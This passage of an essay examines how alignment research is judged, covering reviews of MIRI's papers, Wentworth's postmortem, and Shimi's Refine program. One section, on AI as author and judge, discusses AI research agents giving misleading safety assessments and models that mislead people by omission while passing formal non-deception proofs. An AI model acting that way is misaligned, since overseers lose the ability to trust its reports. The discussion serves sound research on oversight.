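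But knowing how difficult a theory is doesn't help answer any of the three questions. Before the reviews, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that techniques people can use in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, which take three paragraphs to explain and make a reviewer think "I could have thought of that". He said hard-looking proofs were a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". It seems right that a confused field may need a simple definition more than a hard theorem, though Yudkowsky's view is also convenient for MIRI, whose proofs didn't impress people.

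The reviewers did question whether the mathematics fit the problem. "Inductive Coherence", another of the papers, was about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has time to settle. For example, a sensible probability that some very distant digit of pi is a 7 is about 1/10, but ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1. One reviewer saw no reason to think the paper's conditions on such probabilities were the right ones, and complained that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time, which doesn't help a reasoner who is short of time. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers added that a system could meet the definition and still be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as more computation would correct it. Soares replied that earlier ideal methods weren't computable at all, so doubly exponential was progress. They disagree about whether it is useful to understand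 an idealized reasoner, though none of them disputes the mathematics.

On relevance, the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They differed on particular papers, with one adviser rating the paper on self-reasoning about as promising as other safety research and another rating it less promising than usual. Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it is to align an AI whose reasoning nobody understands in a principled way, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI people build first. Reading the papers more carefully wouldn't have settled either question. Ten years later, deep learning is still the leading approach to AI, which somewhat supports the advisers' view.

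MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares gave only an 8% chance that an outside reviewer would call the paper on delayed computations good. If lukewarm reviews were likely either way, they are weak evidence about MIRI's progress. But an institute that was making no progress could make the same prediction. MIRI (2016) granted that its exposition might be weak, or that the importance of its results might be inherently hard to assess from the papers alone.

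Some evidence supports the second explanation. Soares found neither the paper on delays nor "Inductive Coherence" compelling by itself. He was interested in the fact that the simple way to learn statistical patterns didn't combine with the simple way to respect logic. Work on that conflict led to MIRI's result on "logical induction". This was one of the five results under review, but the outside reviewers never saw it, because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential.

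The verdict on a theory can depend heavily on who reads it, as Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI show. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000. It still made a grant partly because it doubted its own assessment, since few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the topic longest, tended to be the most optimistic. In 2017 it raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, although its advisers' opinions on balance still left it skeptical. Changing its mind this much over one enthusiastic reader may well have been sensible. For a later grant of $7,703,750, Open Philanthropy set the amount by aggregating a committee's judgments.

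In 2021, Shimi and several others tried publicly reviewing posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. A reader warned that this might make authors so uncomfortable that they would write less. One reply was that people who publish where other researchers can respond should value a thoughtful review, though reviewers ought to tell them first. Unlike a grade alone, a public review lets readers examine the reviewer's reasons.

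### Questioning the methods themselves

Reviewers and authors also have habitual expectations of what research should look like. In 2022 Shimi and two colleagues on Conjecture's epistemology team interviewed a handful of alignment researchers, including Wentworth and Byrnes, about how they spent their time. The activities the researchers most often named as difficult and time-consuming were running experiments, formalizing intuitions, unifying scattered insights, and proving theorems.

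The team asked whether these were necessary, rather than how to speed them up. It thought researchers were relying on "cached methodologies", patterns that people once chose for a reason and now follow without noticing. One example is the belief that you must prove a statement to learn whether it is true. Complexity theorists had gathered a lot of evidence that P differs from NP, without proving it, by connecting the question to many other problems. The team also pointed out that Einstein developed relativity without new experiments, Faraday found the principles of electromagnetism without formalizing them, and the international temperature scale stitches together 14 separate scales.

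A commenter objected that every one of these examples uses at least one of the four activities. Faraday did experiments, and Einstein formalized. Physicists also divide the labor, so one person can skip experiments because somebody else runs them. Shimi answered that he meant only that no single activity is always required, since there may be a shortcut or the problem may be at a different stage. The commenter agreed but thought this was obvious.

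The commenter then recalled using a supervisor's methods as a PhD student, with too little time to examine the subfield's assumptions. So the modest version of the claim may be worth stating after all, because it can stop a reviewer from dismissing a theory just because it lacks a theorem or an experiment. But the reviewer can't use it to judge whether the theory is right, and someone who discards proof as an unexamined habit still needs another way to check validity.

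### Easy problems and unchecked theories

John Wentworth thinks the field's standards have already failed. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, his December 2024 postmortem, he writes that he had hoped alignment would acquire a paradigm and speed up, but he now calls that hope basically dead. He argues that researchers drift toward problems that are easy and legible, like a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

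Alignment researchers could publish more every year without anyone working on the part of the problem that determines whether powerful AI is safe, even if they are all honest and hardworking. This could happen because projects with quick, visible results attract money and recruits, and those recruits later judge new projects. More experiments wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every experiment could be sound and still concern the wrong problem.

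Wentworth doesn't expect argument to fix this, because people who flinch from a hard problem will find a new rationalization whenever you refute the old one. One critic replied that if certain projects were doomed, Wentworth should be able to convince the people working on them, and he probably couldn't. Flinching would explain that failure, which makes Wentworth's theory hard to refute. But it wouldn't explain a failure to convince informed people with no stake in the projects, so their opinion would be a better test. An organizer of ILIAD, a conference Wentworth had praised, shared some of the concern but found blanket dismissals silly, and thought research on overseeing AI through debate was vitally important.

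The opposing view is that theorists drift further from the real problem than anyone. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that basically all progress in deep learning has been empirical, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions". It expects alignment to go the same way, and is therefore skeptical of Christiano's later mathematical work. Experiments can at least show researchers that they are looking in the wrong place, whereas a theorist who starts from a bad definition can prove valid theorems for years without any sign that something is wrong.

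Experiments are a good way to check whether a theory's concepts fit existing systems, and Wentworth's complaint gives no reason to skip that check. But experiments can't show that a result on those systems is relevant to much more powerful ones. Deep learning's track record can't show this either, because its hacks relied on repeated trial and error, which alignment may not allow.

### AI as author and judge

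These difficulties matter more if AI systems do the research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment or formal methods. To train an AI to do conceptual research, in his narrow sense, or to know when to trust its output, someone has to recognize good work when no test result or proof can settle a disagreement. So Carlsmith would first automate the research that is easier to check, do a huge amount of it, and use the findings to automate the conceptual part safely.

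One of Carlsmith's readers objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. The reader had found very different figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, and you can't decide which to believe just by collecting more data. Carlsmith agreed that scientists have to interpret their measurements, but thought that in a case like this they can keep going back to experiments as they do. That seems right for neurotransmitters, but it is less reassuring when the claim is about AI that nobody has built.

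Formal methods have become much more powerful. In 2026, AI systems prove major open theorems, and computers check the proofs. A proof checker could have settled the dispute over MIRI's lemma without a professor. But it could not have resolved the complaint that "Inductive Coherence" had picked the wrong conditions, because a checker does not test the definitions. Suppose someone defines a "deceptive" model as one that states a falsehood in its output. An AI might then correctly prove that some training method never produces deceptive models, even though the method produces models that mislead people by leaving things out. Even with a better definition, the theorem could be irrelevant, for instance because the training method needs more computation than anyone has.

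Proofs that are easy to produce also make difficulty an even worse proxy for quality. Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers how long another expert would need to get the same results, but the answer is much less informative about a theory if a machine can write the proof. Researchers will have more valid theorems to choose from, but will still have to decide which ones describe a real system and matter for safety.

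Researchers could ask other AI systems to judge the theory. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI research agents could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even without intending sabotage. One reason they give is that nobody can safely put a sufficiently advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty on a test, and then judge how relevant the result is. The other reason is that the agents' errors are correlated, partly because agents can share the same weights.

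If three AI reviewers each miss a fatal flaw one time in ten and their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they tend to miss the same flaws, all three may miss it closer to one time in ten, and three approvals are little better evidence than one. The people who reviewed MIRI's papers disagreed about how hard the results were and how promising the work was, so Open Philanthropy could see that its verdict was uncertain. Copies of one model might have been just as wrong but agreed with each other, which would have hidden that uncertainty.

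## The case for many approaches, and the incubator that tried to create them

Human researchers can make correlated mistakes too, especially if they all learned the field from the same few people. In 2022, Shimi argued that alignment needed more researchers with more varied ideas, and he ran a three-month program to produce such researchers.

### Productive mistakes

Shimi starts from the claim that no existing proposal would solve alignment. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), he goes through seven lines of research he likes and gives a reason to doubt each. For example, he disagrees with how ARC stated the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and he wonders whether Turner's permutations match the way people choose goals.

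He also claims that scientists have often solved hard problems by combining ideas that were partly wrong. Copernicus's sun-centered system, for instance, at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Shimi calls an idea a "productive mistake" if it fails as a solution but reveals something later work can build on. He took the term from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who recalled that his friend Yutaka Taniyama made "many mistakes, mostly in the right direction". Shimura tried to imitate him and found good mistakes hard to make. Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's Last Theorem using a conjecture the two friends had formulated. Shimi thought ARC's problem was useful in the same way because it pushed people either to solve it or to explain why they couldn't. He thought the same of Turner's theorems, which made the doubt about permutations easy to state.

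Finally, he claims that researchers get less and less new evidence from any one angle. He considers Einstein a weaker mathematician than Poincaré, but better at noticing what known physics already implied. So he thinks it is wrong to ask which alignment researcher we would most like ten copies of, because ten different researchers would find more.

These claims support recruiting new people only if the recruits would bring approaches the field lacks, and if someone could tell their useful mistakes from their useless ones. To tell them apart, Shimi borrows a habit from the startup investor Paul Graham, who asks of a lame-sounding idea what great company it could be the first version of. This helps avoid dismissing ideas too quickly, but an imaginative reader can invent a great future for almost any idea.

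### Four levels of pluralism, and the formula for water

Pluralism means pursuing several lines of work in parallel. Shimi distinguishes four levels of it: a researcher can use many methods, and a field can try several approaches to the same statement of a problem, state the problem in several ways, or work on several problems.

His example of individual pluralism is the reconstruction of a Maya sacrifice in which people threw two men into a burning pit. Archaeologists combined evidence from the state of the remains, isotopes that indicate where the men came from, missionaries' reports, oral stories, buildings and images. They needed many tools because the evidence was scattered.

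Shimi relies on *Is Water H2O?*, by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, for the other two levels that he favors. Approach pluralism helped chemists understand electrolysis. When they ran a current through water, hydrogen appeared at one electrode and oxygen at the other, a few inches away. If the current was splitting water molecules, both gases should have come from the same place. Some chemists thought that one part of each molecule traveled invisibly through the water. Others imagined a chain of molecules swapping partners, and Johann Ritter thought electricity was combining with water to make the gases. Electrochemists continued their work without agreeing on one explanation. Svante Arrhenius eventually combined the idea of charged ions from one system with the idea from another that molecules split on their own. Chang thinks Arrhenius couldn't have done this, at least not in that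 way, if a single system had driven out the rest.

Operationalization means the choices that turn a general problem into one concrete enough to work on. Prosaic alignment is an operationalization because it fixes what kind of AI a researcher has to align. Researchers easily stop noticing these choices, and a bad one can mislead a whole field. Chang uses the formula for water as an example of several operationalizations working together.

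Early nineteenth-century chemists knew that 1 gram of hydrogen combines with 8 grams of oxygen. If water is HO, an oxygen atom must weigh 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If water is H2O, each oxygen atom goes with two hydrogen atoms, so it must weigh 16 times as much as one of them. Both formulas fit the measurement, and chemists couldn't choose between them without knowing the atomic weights, which they needed the formula to work out.

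Chemists escaped this circularity by treating atoms in rival ways. Some compared the volumes of gases that combine. Two liters of hydrogen combine with one liter of oxygen, so water is H2O if equal volumes of these gases contain equal numbers of atoms. Others studied which parts of a compound they could replace. They could replace half of the hydrogen in water, which would be impossible if each molecule contained only one hydrogen atom. Each method relied on an assumption that a skeptic could reject, but the methods produced the same formulas, and by the 1860s chemists had reached a consensus.

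The match was good evidence because the methods were so different. A mistake about gas volumes was unlikely to produce the same wrong formula as a mistake about substitution. Alignment researchers who have all read the same posts learn less from agreeing with one another. The chemists' rival systems also each worked well on some experiments, so their supporters could tell which parts were worth keeping. Alignment researchers lack that advantage.

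Shimi distrusts problem pluralism, where a field works on many different problems. Some will be easier than others, and researchers will drift toward those, as Wentworth later complained they had. That is acceptable when the aim is knowledge in general, but alignment researchers have to solve one particular problem. Shimi also couldn't think of a historical case where problem pluralism had clearly helped.

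Shimi didn't think that more pluralism is always better. Linguists have reconstructed much of Proto-Indo-European, the lost ancestor of most European languages, with essentially one method. He pictured evidence as ore buried in a landscape. A field that has found one rich vein can keep digging there, as physicists did with Newton's mechanics, while a field with several veins should dig in several places. He expected alignment to benefit from more approaches and more operationalizations, but admitted that he hadn't yet turned this picture into usable criteria for alignment. Researchers who don't know where the evidence is have a reason to spread out somewhat, but they can't work out from that alone how far to spread, or whether the next new approach is worth more than another person on an old one.

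### Objections to pushing for variety

A commenter on *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* wanted variety but worried that people who try hard to be different might give up careful reasoning too early. The commenter preferred that many people reason carefully and that variety come from that. The commenter also bet that a lot of garbage had looked like garbage from the start, and asked whether the ideas that turned out great had shared anything people could have recognized at the time. Shimi had already conceded that most new ideas would be garbage. But if one strange idea in a hundred is productive and nobody can tell which, somebody has to develop all hundred to find it.

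Another problem is that historians of science can pick their examples from whatever questions people happened to answer, whereas in alignment the question is fixed in advance. In one of Shimi's own examples, computer science grew out of the debate about the foundations of mathematics, but the debaters weren't trying to create it. The formula for water is a better precedent because chemists solved the problem they had started with, though it took them decades. In 2022 Shimi thought alignment researchers might have 5 to 15 years, and he agreed that fundamental science has usually taken longer. He hoped to speed it up by finding out what had held past scientists back.

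The alignment problem might also have no solution. Mathematicians looked for a general formula for fifth-degree equations until Abel and Ruffini showed that no formula using only arithmetic and roots exists. A commenter argued that if a whole community assumes alignment is solvable, too few people will try to prove that it isn't. Shimi replied that he was open to such proofs. The objection fits his view, because looking for an impossibility proof is another, rather neglected approach.

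Roman Leventov, an engineer turned alignment writer, agreed with Shimi about education but opposed his call for far more conceptual approaches. Leventov's *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023) addressed a training program that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. He argued that independent researchers need to be unusually good at philosophy of science, and that the program's seminars barely covered it. In the discussion below the letter, he wrote that 5 to 7 conceptual approaches were probably enough, given short timelines and limited resources.

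In *for alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories*, he argues that any theory of human values much simpler than a human will miss something, so developers should apply several at once. In his example, which uses fictitious numbers, one theory might cover 90% of what people value, a second might raise this to 95%, and a third to 97%. He doubts that all the existing theories share a blind spot, so he would put most of the effort into making a few of them usable instead of waiting for a brilliant new one. *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* concludes that more independent researchers should join teams and stop inventing distinctive theories in relative isolation.

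Leventov's conclusion is reasonable if the difficulty is that each theory leaves out some human values. But existing theories could easily all fail to address another problem, such as an AI that understands human values but doesn't care about them. Another account of what people want wouldn't help with that. One of the program's directors replied that there was some chance alignment would need radically new paradigms, though the program didn't endorse maximizing originality.

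### How Refine worked

Shimi announced his own program, Refine, in April 2022. His employer, Conjecture, hosted it, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid for it. Participants would get travel, housing and a stipend of about $3,000 a month. Each was meant to leave with a "research bet", a new idea promising enough to try for a few months.

Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains Refine's design. Newcomers usually learned the field from a mentor and absorbed the mentor's assumptions, while those who worked alone got almost no feedback. Many also believed, wrongly in Shimi's view, that they first had to master mathematics and philosophy or read all the earlier literature. Shimi therefore served as a generalist mentor who was supposed to find value and flaws in almost any approach without steering people toward an established one.

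He selected mainly for resourcefulness, then for access to unusual ideas, and last for understanding of alignment. His announcement quoted a juggler who took his moves from a ballet, a flock of geese and a paper-punch machine, because other jugglers could copy his moves but not his inspiration.

The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new. The program ran from August to October 2022 and began with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people could come to know anything about alignment.

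For the next ten weeks, participants developed ideas and discussed each one with Shimi, who covered its assumptions, its limits, and what was interesting about how it failed. If the idea led nowhere or wasn't a priority, the participant wrote it up and started on another. Otherwise the participant followed the directions that came out of the discussion. The posts collected on the AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page include Bricman's proposal to tie an AI's internal representations to human ones. Chin wrote a post titled "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time", and a week later asked what would happen if people treated AI safety as a technical engineering safety problem.

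Five established researchers (Steven Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth) had agreed to look at at least a few participants' work and judge whether they found it exciting.

### Zero out of five

Shimi had wanted Refine to produce people with radically different research agendas of their own. In his November 2022 retrospective, *What I Learned Running Refine*, he scored the program 0 out of 5 by that measure. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing a bet, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

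Other results were better. The participants published about 25 posts, some of which Shimi found exciting. In a survey at the end, all five said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

The retrospective doesn't give the five outside researchers' individual verdicts. Shimi reports that several alignment researchers thought the participants had a deep understanding of the problem, and mentions in a footnote that some feedback was negative. He argues that praise is strong evidence in a field that is usually critical. His argument would be more convincing if he had said how many people praised the participants and how many didn't. Some participants had also worked in alignment before, so their understanding may not have come from Refine. And the five had agreed to look for exciting ideas, which a person can lack even with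 a deep understanding of the problem.

A result of 0 out of 5 rules out very little. If the program gave each participant a 20% chance of developing a radically new agenda, it would produce none about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The result is stronger evidence against a 50% success rate, which would produce none only about 3% of the time. When a reader asked for statistics from similar programs, which could have indicated what rate to expect, Shimi wasn't aware of any.

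The survey has a different weakness. Participants can report that they enjoyed Refine and learned from it, but they can only guess what they would have done without it. To find out, Shimi would have needed a comparison group, such as equally promising applicants he had turned away. Participants were also judging a mentor who had just spent three months helping them, which may have made their answers more favorable.

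Another researcher who had talked with Shimi about Refine thought it was more successful than he did. This person expected very few genuinely new directions even from a perfect program, and thought the most common successes would be variations on existing approaches. Three months was clearly too short. A good evaluation of such a program probably has to include progress toward a new agenda, which outside researchers could have judged.

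### Why Shimi stopped

Shimi blamed the result on three things. He had advertised on websites and chat servers for effective altruists and rationalists, so he got a fairly uniform group of applicants and had no chance of finding, say, a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant also fell short on at least one trait that independent researchers need, such as generating their own ideas or tolerating the hardships of working alone. And he had spent too much time discussing his own concepts and giving feedback. He now wanted more exercises, an early effort to find flaws in models of alignment, and a broad survey of existing research.

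The recruitment problem probably mattered, since people who read the same websites are unlikely to have very different ideas. The proposed tour of existing research seems to conflict with Refine's purpose, because Shimi had worried that newcomers pick up the field's assumptions as they learn it. All three explanations assume that a better-run program would have worked. After one cohort, he couldn't tell whether that was true or whether nobody can produce original researchers on demand in three months.

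His deeper doubt was about the goal of creating researchers, which left it to them to work out what solving alignment requires. He thought this could make sense with plenty of time, or for someone with no ideas of their own, but his epistemology team at Conjecture was working on that question. He also thought most people who ran training programs were better at it than he was. He planned no second cohort, and gave the organizers of SERI MATS some of his ideas, including productive mistakes and a reading list in the history of science.

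In June 2023, critics on the EA Forum said they thought most of Conjecture's public research was of low quality, and complained that its posts often left their assumptions and evidence unclear. Conjecture's own epistemology team recommended stating one's assumptions. The critics also called Refine unsuccessful, but they cited Shimi's retrospective, so they add no independent evidence about it. They did make the useful point that a rigorous negative result can save other people from a dead end. For that to happen, the author has to explain the mistake well enough for others to learn from it.

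### Shimi's later work

ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, lists Shimi as a policy researcher. He also worked with Leahy, Alfour and colleagues on *The Compendium*, which collects their main arguments about the race to build AGI.

He still writes about methods on his blog. In 2022 he thought alignment was making progress, but in *A Methodologist's Apology* he writes that it has made "next to no progress in ten years". He offers no measure of progress, so this is better evidence of his change of mind than of the state of the field. The essay's main idea is that methods work by exploiting regularities in the world and fail where those are missing, which generalizes his earlier point about physicists and dull functions. Cooks, unlike bakers, can ignore exact quantities because most dishes taste fine anyway.

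Shimi uses the term "citrus advice" for methods that people use without knowing why they work. Sailors prevented scurvy with lemon juice, but the Royal Navy didn't know that vitamin C was the reason, switched to limes, and lost the protection. The advice to pursue many approaches may be citrus advice. It worked for nineteenth-century chemists, who could easily run experiments and compare the results, but Shimi hasn't shown that it works for people who can't.
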